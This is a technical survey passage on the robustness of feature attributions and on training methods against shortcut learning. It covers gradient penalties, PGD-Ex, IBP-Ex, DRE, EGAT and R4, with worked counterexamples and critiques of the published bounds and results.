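Moving to probabilities or the loss does not make gradients reliable in general. Srinivas and Fleuret add a wave of small height ε and high frequency m to the loss, which changes the loss by at most ε but can change its derivative with respect to each feature by mε. A similar wave can hide a shortcut. The function

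f = x₁ + x₂ − sin(200π·x₂)/(200π)

never differs from x₁ + x₂ by more than 0.0016, yet its shortcut gradient is exactly zero at x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The gradient reaches 2 only 0.005 away, so this function is extremely fragile, and anyone who checked the neighbourhood of a training point would notice.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that if the data lie on a surface inside the input space, a function defined on that surface can be extended to the whole space with any chosen derivatives perpendicular to the surface. Suppose the core feature x₁ and the shortcut x₂ always satisfied x₂ = 2x₁ in the data. The outputs on the data would then determine the sum ½ ∂f/∂x₁ + ∂f/∂x₂, but not how much each feature contributes to it.

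These are all constructed examples, and they do not establish that ordinary training produces such models. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why ordinary networks have such orderly gradients when the softmax does not require them. They suspect that training makes the logits follow the data distribution, but leave open why it would.

### Changes that nobody chose

Fragility is the largest change in an attribution within a neighbourhood of the input, and the typical change there may be far smaller. Natural shifts, such as a new camera or hospital, are not chosen to cause the largest change, so fragility may overstate their effect. But a new camera also changes an image much more than an invisible perturbation does, so attributions may still change even when fragility is low at a small radius. Whether attributions remain stable under natural shift has to be measured separately.

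An explanation fitted to data can fail when the inputs shift, even without an attacker. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) describes a model that predicts from the sign of x₂ and an explanation that uses the sign of x₁. While the two features are perfectly correlated, the explanation reproduces every prediction. If they become independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, it reproduces only half of them. LIME can fail in the same way, but an input gradient is the derivative of the model itself, so correlated data cannot cause this error.

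Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, measured how Grad-CAM heatmaps change on photographs from a camera location not used in training. They used Terra Incognita, a set of about 11,000 wildlife photographs in ten classes from four camera locations. They trained on three locations, tested on the fourth, and repeated this with each location held out. To score a heatmap's faithfulness, they blurred the photograph and then restored its pixels in the heatmap's order of importance. The score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence in the correct class as pixels are restored, so it is high if the first few pixels restore most of the confidence.

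For ordinary training, the score fell by a quarter, from 0.778 on familiar locations to 0.584 on the unseen one. It also fell for GroupDRO and IRM, two training methods designed for accuracy across distributions, from 0.742 to 0.597 and from 0.612 to 0.520 respectively. On a second task, predicting urban land use, the average cosine similarity between the models' input gradients and those of models that experts had verified fell from 0.535 to −0.113 on an unseen continental region.

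Li and colleagues conclude that explanations can be unreliable under shift even when the prediction is correct. Their evidence for correct predictions is a set of example images in which the network classifies the animal correctly but the heatmap highlights tree branches. If the network did use the branches, such a heatmap may be perfectly faithful. The averages are better evidence about faithfulness, but Li and colleagues do not say that the averages cover only correct predictions. They could include many wrong ones, since ordinary training reaches just 46.1% accuracy at an unseen location. Part of the drop may also come from the network's lower confidence in the correct class, regardless of how well the heatmap ranks the pixels. Li and colleagues rescale the correct class's logit to make models comparable, which may remove some of this effect.

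Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE) is a training method that needs no masks. It pairs two training images x and x′ of the same class from different locations and blends them into τx + (1 − τ)x′, with τ drawn at random. It blends their heatmaps in the same proportion and penalises the difference between this blend and the heatmap of the blended image. A second penalty keeps heatmaps sparse, because uniform heatmaps would satisfy the first penalty without being informative.

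With DRE, the faithfulness score on unseen Terra Incognita locations rose from 0.584 to 0.644, and accuracy rose from 46.1% to 53.0%. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.5%. The accuracies for ordinary training come from an earlier benchmark by other researchers, not from matched runs. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) later trained DRE on a single VLCS collection at a time, a hard setting for a method that learns by blending images from different sources. Across six transfers from two of the collections, DRE had lower accuracy than ordinary training in four, but a higher area under the curve in four.

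Consistent heatmaps are not necessarily faithful. When Li and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty but dropped the consistency penalty, they got the most consistent heatmaps of any variant on the collection they tested, perhaps because sparse maps have less that can differ. But this variant scored lower than ordinary training on both faithfulness (0.698 against 0.758) and accuracy (71.2% against 74.6%).

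### Testing an explanation by deleting features

Partly blurred photographs, like those in this test, do not occur in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines the same problem for text, where tests delete words or replace them with a special mask token. Suppose a language model is trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the test replaces it with the mask token and records the change in confidence. But the model was never trained on a lone mask token with a label, so its output for that token depends largely on its random starting weights and other settings, and every importance score is calculated from that arbitrary output.

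Hase and colleagues propose training models on inputs with deleted words, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. They add a copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random and its label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six data sets, but raised accuracy on inputs with deleted words by up to 22.9 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, they used random search to find the words whose removal would lower confidence most, and scored the explanation by the size of the drop. The drop was 56 points for ordinary models but only 32 for models trained on deleted inputs. They argue that confidence is easier to push to an extreme when the input is unfamiliar, so the higher score does not indicate a better explanation.

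The problem is worse under distribution shift. If a half-blurred photograph comes from an unseen camera, both the blur and the camera are unfamiliar to the model, and a lower score could come from a worse heatmap or from a less predictable response to the blur. Scores also depend on how the test changes the pixels. In an experiment described in *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the value that replaced the deleted pixels. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), a brain-scan classifier trained for consistent Grad-CAM maps had a better score when the test inserted pixels (from 0.73 to 0.78) but a worse one when it deleted them (from 0.36 to 0.41).

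*F-Fidelity* (2024) addresses this problem for existing models by fine-tuning the network on randomly masked inputs, then deleting no more of each input during the test than was masked during fine-tuning. The resulting score describes the fine-tuned network, which may use different evidence from the original.

### Measurements without deletion

One can also compare attributions directly, but the result depends on the measure used. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) computed gradients on pictures of clothing for two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The two gradient maps scored 0.70 on a standard measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was only 0.001. Someone inspecting the maps by eye could easily miss that the second network was never trained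 on clothing.

Stable feature rankings do not prove that a model still performs well. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tracked a fraud detector built from random decision trees over four successive periods, in which the distributions of 54% to 70% of the 376 input features changed. The share of importance held by the top five features fell only from 0.18 to 0.17, while the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20.

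The largest recent measurement under natural shift comes from chest X-rays. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on images from one American hospital. They examined 303,768 decisions per model at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Their measure, enrichment, is the share of the attribution that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers, so an even spread gives 1. Enrichment is a coarse measure of plausibility and does not directly measure faithfulness.

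The convolutional network's heatmaps did not change between hospitals in their average concentration on the chest across all findings. In like-for-like comparisons, however, they were less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's heatmaps became more concentrated overall at Stanford and changed in both directions in Hanoi. These changes did not track performance. In Hanoi, both models separated sick from healthy patients better than at the training hospital, probably because Hanoi's labels were cleaner.

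Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a plausible heatmap indicates a correct decision by computing the chance that a correct positive finding has higher enrichment than a wrong one. For the convolutional network, this was 0.48 at the training hospital, about the same as guessing, and 0.62 in Hanoi. Much of the difference arose because the network flagged a different mix of findings in Hanoi. They then fitted an error detector at the training hospital using both confidence and enrichment. In this detector, a more concentrated heatmap slightly raised the predicted chance of error. In Hanoi the relation was reversed, and adding enrichment made the detector worse than using confidence alone. Neither network was trained with a penalty on its explanations, so training with masks might still make the link between plausible heatmaps and correct decisions more stable.

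## Training against changes in the irrelevant features

If a model should ignore the irrelevant features, a developer can train it to do so directly and leave attributions out. Heo and colleagues proposed this as an alternative to the masked gradient penalty. They alter the masked features of each training example, keep the label, and require the network to classify the altered example correctly. For a skin image, this means that a benign lesion must stay benign whatever happens to the colours inside the patch. The training procedure minimises

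Σₙ { ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + α max ℓ(f(xₙ + ε ⊙ mₙ), yₙ) }, with the maximum over all ε whose entries lie between −κ and κ

The first term is the usual task loss. The second is the highest loss that altering the masked features can cause, where κ limits how much each feature can change and α sets the term's weight.

The choice of κ matters a lot. In the two-unit ReLU network described under saturation, the output is flat for every shortcut value above ½. At a training example with y = +1 and a shortcut value of 1, alterations of up to 0.5 do not change the output, so the second term detects no more than a gradient penalty would. An alteration can change the predicted class only when κ exceeds 1.25. Heo and colleagues saw a similar pattern on their version of Decoy-MNIST. When they searched for the worst alteration with κ = 0.1, worst-group accuracy was 13.6%, close to the 10.5% of an ordinary network.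 It was between 51% and 59% with κ between 2 and 4, and fell to 43% with κ = 5.

### Three ways to approximate the worst alteration

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a neural network, so Heo and colleagues compare three approximations.

Avg-Ex adds random Gaussian noise to the masked features and averages the loss over several draws. This method is simple, but it doesn't guarantee good behavior in the worst case, and random noise rarely comes close to that case. Suppose a linear model gives equal weight to 1,000 irrelevant features. If all of them move by one unit in the harmful direction, the output changes about 32 times as much as it typically does under random noise with a standard deviation of one unit.

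PGD-Ex searches for a harmful alteration by projected gradient descent. It computes how the loss changes with the masked features, moves them a step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any feature that has left the permitted range. After seven steps, the network trains on the result. The search can get stuck at an alteration that is only locally worst, so it offers no guarantee either.

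IBP-Ex uses interval bound propagation, which starts with the range from x − κ to x + κ for every masked pixel and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's value. IBP-Ex then computes the loss from the lowest score in the correct class's range and the highest scores in the other classes' ranges. If the correct class still scores highest, no change of up to κ in the masked pixels can alter the prediction for that training image.

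The ranges are often much too wide. If two hidden units both equal x₂ and the output is their difference, the output is always zero. But if x₂ can lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives an output range of −2 to 2, because it treats the two units as independent. The excess width grows with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) still reports severe limitations of such training on harder data sets. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the leading methods for certified robustness now combine interval bounds with a search for harmful examples.

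### Coverage instead of smoothness

Heo and colleagues support their proposal with a second theorem about the Gaussian process they used for the gradient penalty. For a function fitted with a robust training method, Theorem 2 states that

|f(x + [0, δ]) − f(x)| ≤ 2C · (α/β) · δ_max · f_max

Here α and β again describe the distribution of length scales, so α is not the loss weight above. δ_max is the largest change in the shortcut within the input domain, and f_max is the largest output.

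C is called coverage, but it measures a gap, so a smaller C is better. An input is covered if the model's loss there is below a small threshold. C is the greatest distance, measured along the shortcut, from any input to the nearest covered one. In the two-unit example, suppose the shortcut ranges from −1 to 1 and training succeeds for every value within κ of 1. Then C is 1.5 when κ = 0.5 and zero when κ = 2.

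The output's slope limits how much it can change between covered inputs, so a smaller gap between them gives a tighter bound. With the gradient penalty, a developer could limit this change only by making the whole function smoother. Here, the developer can instead reduce C without altering the response to the core feature.

The theorem does not show that Avg-Ex, PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex achieves a small C. The proof also bounds the slope by assuming that all terms in a sum have the same sign, which may not be true, and it ignores small differences in output between covered inputs. The general idea still holds despite these gaps, but the exact bound may not.

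### Many irrelevant features

Robust training also has a weakness, which Heo and colleagues illustrate with a linear regression in their Proposition 1. In the training data, each of D irrelevant features equals the target y exactly, while one core feature equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. If Avg-Ex adds noise of variance 1 to the irrelevant features, the fitted model gives each of them a weight of 1/(D + K) and the core feature a weight of K/(D + K). The irrelevant features keep some weight because the best estimate of y weights each feature by the inverse of its noise variance, and many noisy copies of y are very informative together.

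With K = 10 and D = 10, the core feature has a weight of 0.5 and the irrelevant features have 0.05 each, or 0.5 together. With D = 990, the core feature's weight falls to 0.01 and the irrelevant features together have 0.99. If all irrelevant features then switched to −y, the first model would output 0 on average and the second model would output −0.98y. Raising the noise variance to 100 increases the core weight for D = 990 to about 0.5.

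The gradient penalty has the same weakness. In a linear model with squared error, adding noise of variance σ² to a feature raises the expected loss by σ² times the feature's squared weight, and a masked gradient penalty with λ = σ² adds the same amount. Proposition 1 therefore gives no reason to expect combining the two methods to work better than using one at greater strength.

The proposition also does not cover training on the true worst case. In that case, the largest possible change in a linear model's output is κ times the sum of the absolute irrelevant weights, and spreading the same total absolute weight over more features does not reduce it. Heo and colleagues attribute the other methods' difficulty in high dimensions to poor solutions of the inner maximisation. Ghitu and colleagues argue that IBP-Ex weakens too, because their upper bound on the size of the irrelevant weights grows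 with the square root of the number of irrelevant features. But their definitions allow all these features to change at once, so a tighter bound holds without the square root.

### Results of the combined methods

Heo and colleagues also added the gradient penalty to PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex. The table gives their worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs, and the training time on the skin images relative to ordinary training.

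| Method | Decoy-MNIST (%) | Plant (%) | ISIC (%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 2.3 |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | not reported |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 4.9 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | 2.2 |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 7.0 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | 3.5 |

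On Decoy-MNIST, the combinations roughly double the accuracy of either method alone. Heo and colleagues explain this with the gradient measurements described earlier, which used IBP-Ex for the network trained on perturbed inputs. The penalty reduced the network's dependence on the decoy but also on the digit, while IBP-Ex preserved dependence on the digit but left some on the decoy. They report that the combined network has both a low decoy gradient and a low ratio of decoy gradient to digit gradient, but they do not give the numbers.

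Varying the settings suggests that both parts contribute. In the combination with PGD-Ex, reducing λ from 1 to 0.0001 lowered worst-group accuracy from 95.8% to 57.2%, and reducing κ from 3 to 0.0001 instead lowered it to 40.1%. Adding PGD-Ex also helped penalties on other attributions. A penalty on integrated gradients reached 17.6% alone and 62.1% with PGD-Ex, and one on contextual decomposition reached 10.0% and 64.2%. With a small vision transformer, however, adding a penalty on attention maps to PGD-Ex made little difference (39.4% against 37.4%).

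The gain from combining the methods depends on the data set. Ghitu and colleagues repeated the comparison on an easier version of Decoy-MNIST with a small corner patch, where the gradient penalty reached 85.4%, IBP-Ex 83.7% and the combination 88.1%. This fits the idea that the methods complement each other mainly when many features are irrelevant, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

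### Plant and skin images

On the plant images, PGD-Ex beats the gradient penalty by ten points, but adding the penalty to PGD-Ex does not help. The test images again had a constant background, this time set to the average pixel value of the training set. As Heo and colleagues acknowledge, any method that makes the network rely less on the background can do well on this test. Replacing the background with a constant also resembles the alterations used in PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex, which may favour these methods. In the rerun by Ghitu and colleagues, the gradient penalty reached 64.8% and IBP-Ex 72.4%, but the standard deviations were about 21 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

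Another test added noise to the plant backgrounds. With the weakest noise, the gradient penalty had a worst-group accuracy of 66.1% alone and 67.2% when combined with PGD-Ex. With the strongest noise, the figures were 34.8% and 50.8%, the latter about what guessing would achieve on two classes. Adding PGD-Ex therefore helped most when the background changed a lot, as one would expect if the gradient penalty protects mainly against small changes.

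The ISIC results are less clear. Worst-group accuracy was 60.2% with the gradient penalty (standard deviation 7.4 points) and 64.4% with PGD-Ex (4.3 points), so three runs are too few to tell which is better. Compared with ordinary training, combining the gradient penalty with PGD-Ex raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on malignant lesions from 79.6% to 70.4%, a loss that worst-group accuracy does not show. An ordinary network can use the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer, so some of this loss is expected when a network stops using the shortcut. In a clinic, though, missing a cancer is usually worse than a false alarm.

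Heo and colleagues also tested the networks on benign images after filling the patches with an average colour that resembled skin. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for PGD-Ex, from 98.5% to 81.6% for IBP-Ex, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for IBP-Ex with the gradient penalty. Networks trained to tolerate changes within the patch thus still relied on it. Heo and colleagues suggest that IBP-Ex did better because it covers every combination of pixel values in the permitted range, while PGD-Ex trains on a single alteration that may not be the worst. However, the standard deviations after removal were between 9.5 and 17 points, and the test did not include an ordinary network.

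### Larger image networks

Random noise seems to work better on a larger scale. Singla and colleagues, who used it before Heo and colleagues did, trained a ResNet-50 on their million masked ImageNet photographs and measured core accuracy, which is accuracy when noise is added outside the core region. Core accuracy was 52.0% with ordinary training, 54.4% with the gradient penalty, 59.2% with random noise and 63.9% with both. Because the test adds the same kind of noise as the training, part of this gain may come from tolerance to noise rather than less use of shortcuts. They also found that networks overfit to the noise and lost accuracy on clean images, so they left the noise out of a random share of training batches.

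Heo and colleagues tested PGD-Ex on their six-class subset of Salient ImageNet. Relative core sensitivity rose from 47.9 with ordinary training to 52.5 with the gradient penalty, 58.7 with PGD-Ex and 65.0 with both. Accuracy fell from 96.4% with ordinary training to 88.3% with the gradient penalty alone, but only to 94.6% with both.

### Altering every feature

In all these methods, the mask restricts the alterations to irrelevant features. Standard adversarial training alters every feature, which can make the model rely more on shortcuts. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows this for linear regression. Training that limits the overall size of the perturbation (its ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ norm) increases reliance on spurious features. Training that limits the change to each feature separately does so only if the spurious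 features have a larger scale than the core ones. Singla and colleagues observed a similar effect in pretrained ResNets, whose relative core sensitivity averaged 44 after ordinary training and 38 after adversarial training.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, alter the whole image but again use attributions to guide the network. Their method, EGAT, searches for a small harmful perturbation and then penalises the changes it causes in both the prediction and the Grad-CAM heatmap. A further term pulls the heatmap towards a guide map, and another blends images of the same class and their heatmaps, much as DRE does. By default, the guide map is the photograph in greyscale, so no human-made masks are needed. But this map marks bright pixels as relevant, so it would rate a white wall as more relevant than a black dog.

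Chen and colleagues trained on one VLCS photograph collection at a time and tested on the other three. Over the twelve transfers, EGAT averaged 65.9% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for ordinary training, and did better in eleven. The largest gain was from VOC2007 to LabelMe, where accuracy rose from 52.6% to 64.6%. A plain penalty on the input gradient of all pixels, with no guide map, averaged 63.6%, about half of EGAT's improvement. EGAT also had the best average rank of the six methods, 2.17, but the ranks are doubtful because some results may have been copied by mistake. For both DRE and SGDrop, a method that hides the most salient features during training, three pairs of results are identical when the training and test collections are swapped.

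Chen and colleagues removed individual terms only in tests on familiar collections, so these results do not show how much the explanation terms contribute to accuracy under shift. The best evidence that the guide map matters is that replacing it with human-labelled maps raised the accuracy of networks trained on Caltech101 from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007 and from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09. Heavy noise in the greyscale map lowered accuracy on all three unseen collections.

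Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for stability under shift. If only the background changes, by an amount Δ, their Lemma 1 bounds the change in output by

‖∇_bg f(x)‖ · ‖Δ‖ + (κ_Φ/2) · ‖Δ‖²

where ∇_bg f(x) is the gradient on the background at the training image, and κ_Φ limits how fast the gradient can change between inputs. The lemma assumes that the input splits cleanly into object and background, that the label depends only on the object, and that the object is identical in training and test images. For the cubic from the earlier example, reversing the shortcut gives a first term of 0 and a second term of 6, while the output actually changes by 2.

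Chen and colleagues conclude that EGAT provably changes its output less under shift than standard adversarial training does. This would require a proof that EGAT reduces both the background gradient and κ_Φ, but they give only an informal argument. The lemma also treats the explanation as an input gradient, whereas EGAT stabilises Grad-CAM heatmaps. In a ReLU network, the input gradient jumps at region borders, so a finite κ_Φ may not exist. Finally, the VLCS collections differ in their objects as well as their backgrounds, so the lemma does not apply to the transfers on which Chen and colleagues measured the gains.

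## Penalising attributions in a neighbourhood of each training point

PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex alter the masked features and constrain the model's output. Ghitu and colleagues alter the same features but constrain the gradient. They call their method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons", because it extends the masked gradient penalty (R3) from each training point to the inputs around it. It minimises

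Σₙ { ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + λ max ‖mₙ ⊙ ∇ₓf(xₙ + mₙ ⊙ ξ)‖ }, with the maximum over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

Here ξ is a change to the input, ε is the radius of the neighbourhood, and the mask restricts the change to irrelevant features. For a skin image, the second term is the largest gradient on the patch over all recolourings of the patch within that radius.

### Three approximations

Computing the maximum exactly is intractable even for fully connected networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways.

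Rand-R4 draws k random changes to the masked features, computes the gradient at each altered input and keeps the largest value found. This takes k forward and backward passes per example. The result is a lower bound on the true maximum, which may lie between the samples. The two-unit ReLU network from the earlier example is flat for shortcut values above ½ and has a slope of 2 just below. With a radius of 0.6 around the training value 1, the sloping part makes up one twelfth of the neighbourhood, so ten random samples would all miss it 42% of the time.

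Adv-R4 searches for the maximum by projected gradient descent, which takes 2k passes for k steps. It also gives a lower bound, since the search can stop at a local maximum. As written, the search starts at the training input, where the change in the gradient is zero and the derivative of that change gives no direction, so an implementation needs a different first step.

Cert-R4 computes an upper bound using interval arithmetic, like IBP-Ex, but applies it to the backward pass as well. The forward pass gives a range for the input of every ReLU. If the range is entirely positive, the unit's slope is 1; if it is entirely negative, the slope is 0; otherwise, the slope is between 0 and 1. The backward pass multiplies these slope ranges by the weights and returns a range for each entry of the gradient. In the two-unit network with radius 2, both slopes could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the range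 for the shortcut gradient is −2 to 2, although the true gradient is never negative. Cert-R4 needs two forward and backward passes per example, fewer than the other variants.

The objective uses the norm of the masked gradient at the altered input, but Ghitu and colleagues define all three variants through the change in the gradient between the original and the altered input. This change can be zero even when a model relies on the shortcut. For example, the linear function x₁ + x₂ has the same gradient everywhere, so the change is zero at any radius, yet its shortcut gradient is 1 and it misclassifies every reversed example. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, the source of the interval bounds in Cert-R4, stronger penalties on the change alone made a classifier more linear on a small two-dimensional data set, and the strongest made it linear everywhere.

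Adding the ordinary gradient penalty to any of the variants closes this gap, because the gradient's norm at an altered input is at most its norm at the original input plus the size of the change in the gradient. Ghitu and colleagues do describe R4 as minimising the R3 loss and the fragility together. For Cert-R4, one could also bound the norm directly from the gradient ranges.

### What the bound proves

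Suppose that after training, the masked gradient has a norm of at most δ* everywhere in the neighbourhood of a training point. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that altering the masked features within that neighbourhood changes the output by at most

δ*ε(1 + ε/2)

They derive this from the Taylor expansion shown earlier. The first-order term is at most δ*ε. The second-order term depends on the matrix of second derivatives, whose norm they also bound by δ*, on the grounds that the gradient is bounded.

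A bounded gradient does not imply bounded second derivatives. The function x₁ + x₂ − sin(200π·x₂)/(200π), used earlier to hide a shortcut, has a gradient between 0 and 2 with respect to the shortcut x₂, but its second derivative reaches 628. In a ReLU network, second derivatives do not exist at the borders between linear regions.

The conclusion survives because a simpler argument gives a better result. If Δ is a change to the masked features, then

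f(x + Δ) − f(x) = ∫ ∇f(x + tΔ)ᵀΔ dt, taken from t = 0 to t = 1

Since Δ is zero outside the mask, the change in output depends only on the masked gradient, whose norm is at most δ* along the whole path. The output therefore changes by at most δ*‖Δ‖ ≤ δ*ε. This is the mean value inequality, which needs no second derivatives and holds for ReLU networks. With a radius of 2, it lowers the bound from 4δ* to 2δ*.

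The correction weakens one argument for R4 over its closest rival, IBP-Ex combined with the gradient penalty. The corrected bound no longer contains the higher-order term δ*ε²/2, which Ghitu and colleagues argue the combination does not account for. IBP-Ex also constrains the loss directly over the whole neighbourhood, so it already covers any effect of the second derivatives on the output there.

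Their other argument compares the methods on a linear model with weights w and k irrelevant features. They state that

‖w ⊙ m‖ ≤ √k·τ/ε for IBP-Ex, and ‖w ⊙ m‖ ≤ τ for R4

and infer that only IBP-Ex suffers when there are many irrelevant features. But τ does not measure the same thing in both inequalities. For IBP-Ex, it is the largest change in the output within the neighbourhood. If it meant this for R4 as well, the second inequality would be false. A model with a weight of 1 on a single irrelevant feature and a radius of 0.5 has τ = 0.5, which is smaller than the weight. The proof seems to let τ stand for the norm of the masked gradient when it turns to R4. In a linear model that norm is ‖w ⊙ m‖ itself, so the inequality becomes trivial. With τ as the largest change in output for both methods, the tighter bound mentioned earlier, τ/ε, holds for both.

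A linear model is also a poor test of the idea behind R4. Its gradient is the same at every input, so the maximum over the neighbourhood equals the value at the training point, and R4 reduces to the ordinary gradient penalty without the square.

### How large the neighbourhood has to be

The corrected bound covers only changes no larger than ε. In the two-feature example, reversing the shortcut moves it between 1 and −1, a distance of 2, so the bound can protect against a reversal only if ε is at least 2.

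With a radius of 0.5, R4, like PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex, gives the two-unit ReLU network a penalty of zero because the network is flat throughout both neighbourhoods.

With a radius of 1, the two neighbourhoods meet at zero. If the model adds a function of the core feature to a function of the shortcut, zero penalty means that the function of the shortcut is flat on both sides of zero. It therefore has the same value at −1 and 1, so reversing the shortcut doesn't change the model's output.

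Neural networks are not restricted to such sums, however. Each neighbourhood keeps the core feature at its training value, so the penalty says nothing about negative shortcut values when the core feature is 0.5, or about positive ones when it is −0.5. The function

f = 3x₁ + 2 ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁ − 1) − 2 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

exploits this. A small ReLU network can represent it exactly.

| Core feature x₁ | Shortcut x₂ | Output f | Correct sign |
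|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 (training) | 1.5 | + |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | + |
| 0.5 | −1 (reversed) | −0.5 | + |
| −0.5 | −1 (training) | −1.5 | − |
| −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | − |
| −0.5 | 1 (reversed) | 0.5 | − |

The function is flat for shortcut values between 0 and 2 when x₁ = 0.5, and between −2 and 0 when x₁ = −0.5. Its penalty is therefore zero for any radius up to 1, but the function gets every reversed example wrong.

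For a radius between 1 and 2, similar functions exist that change only on the part of the path outside the neighbourhood. So in general, each example's neighbourhood has to reach the shortcut's other value, at distance 2. At that radius, if the shortcut gradient stays below 0.75 throughout the neighbourhood, the bound guarantees that reversing the shortcut changes the output by less than 1.5. The training outputs are 1.5 and −1.5, so no prediction flips.

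In the original Decoy-MNIST, a much smaller radius could be enough. Neighbouring shades of the grey square are about 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model adds its response to the square to its response to the digit, letting each pixel of the square vary by 0.05 would therefore close the gaps between shades.

The radius also depends on how distance is measured. Changing 1,000 pixel values by 0.5 each is a move of 0.5 when measured by the largest single change, but 15.8 in Euclidean distance. If the gradient's Euclidean norm is δ*, the output could change by up to 15.8δ*. R4's guarantee therefore weakens as the number of masked features grows, contrary to the linear comparison.

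On the skin images, a larger radius alone cannot solve the problem. Only benign images with a patch have masks. A large enough neighbourhood of such an image includes the same lesion without its patch, so R4 can train the network not to change its output when the patch is removed. But no neighbourhood includes a malignant lesion with a patch. As in the function above, a network could ignore the patch on benign lesions and still respond to it on malignant ones. The usual accuracy figures would not reveal this, because the test images also contain no malignant lesions with patches.

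Ghitu and colleagues argue for a moderate to large radius, but their reported experiments vary the data, masks, weight decay and network size, not the radius. The nearest evidence comes from Heo and colleagues, who varied the radius when combining PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty on their harder version of Decoy-MNIST. Worst-group accuracy was 30.0% with a radius of 0.1, 91.3% with 1, 95.8% with 3 and 86.3% with 5. PGD-Ex constrains outputs rather than gradients, but it too worked only with a large radius.

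### Worst-group accuracy

Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on the four image data sets described at the start and on two new ones. Decoy DERM is a collection of skin photographs with a small coloured patch added to the corner of each. The patch's colour matches the label in the training set but is unrelated to it in the test set. For Decoy IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the team put the word "spielberg" before every positive training review and "jonah" before every negative one, then inserted one of the two at random into each test review.

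The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs. Smooth-R3 applies the gradient penalty to a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plant | Decoy IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 48.4 ± 0.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| R3 | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 68.3 ± 8.8 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 | 64.7 ± 19.7 |
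| Smooth-R3 | 85.3 ± 1.9 | 70.8 ± 7.1 | 64.6 ± 10.5 | 61.9 ± 24.5 | 68.6 ± 25.3 |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7 ± 4.2 | 67.5 ± 9.6 | 69.6 ± 11.7 | 72.4 ± 21.2 | not tested |
| IBP-Ex and R3 | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 5.6 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 | not tested |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 | 74.0 ± 5.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 70.5 ± 1.3 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 | 83.0 ± 12.3 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4.9 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 | not tested |

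Cert-R4 improves most clearly on Decoy-MNIST, where its worst-group error is about 5%, against 12% for the best earlier method, with little variation between runs. On Decoy DERM, its lead in worst-group accuracy is about as large as the variation between runs, but its average accuracy (78.2 ± 0.6) is well above that of Smooth-R3 (71.0 ± 2.4). On ISIC, Cert-R4 performs about as well as IBP-Ex combined with R3. Rand-R4 does best there despite being the crudest of the three approximations, so a closer approximation of the maximum does not always give higher accuracy.

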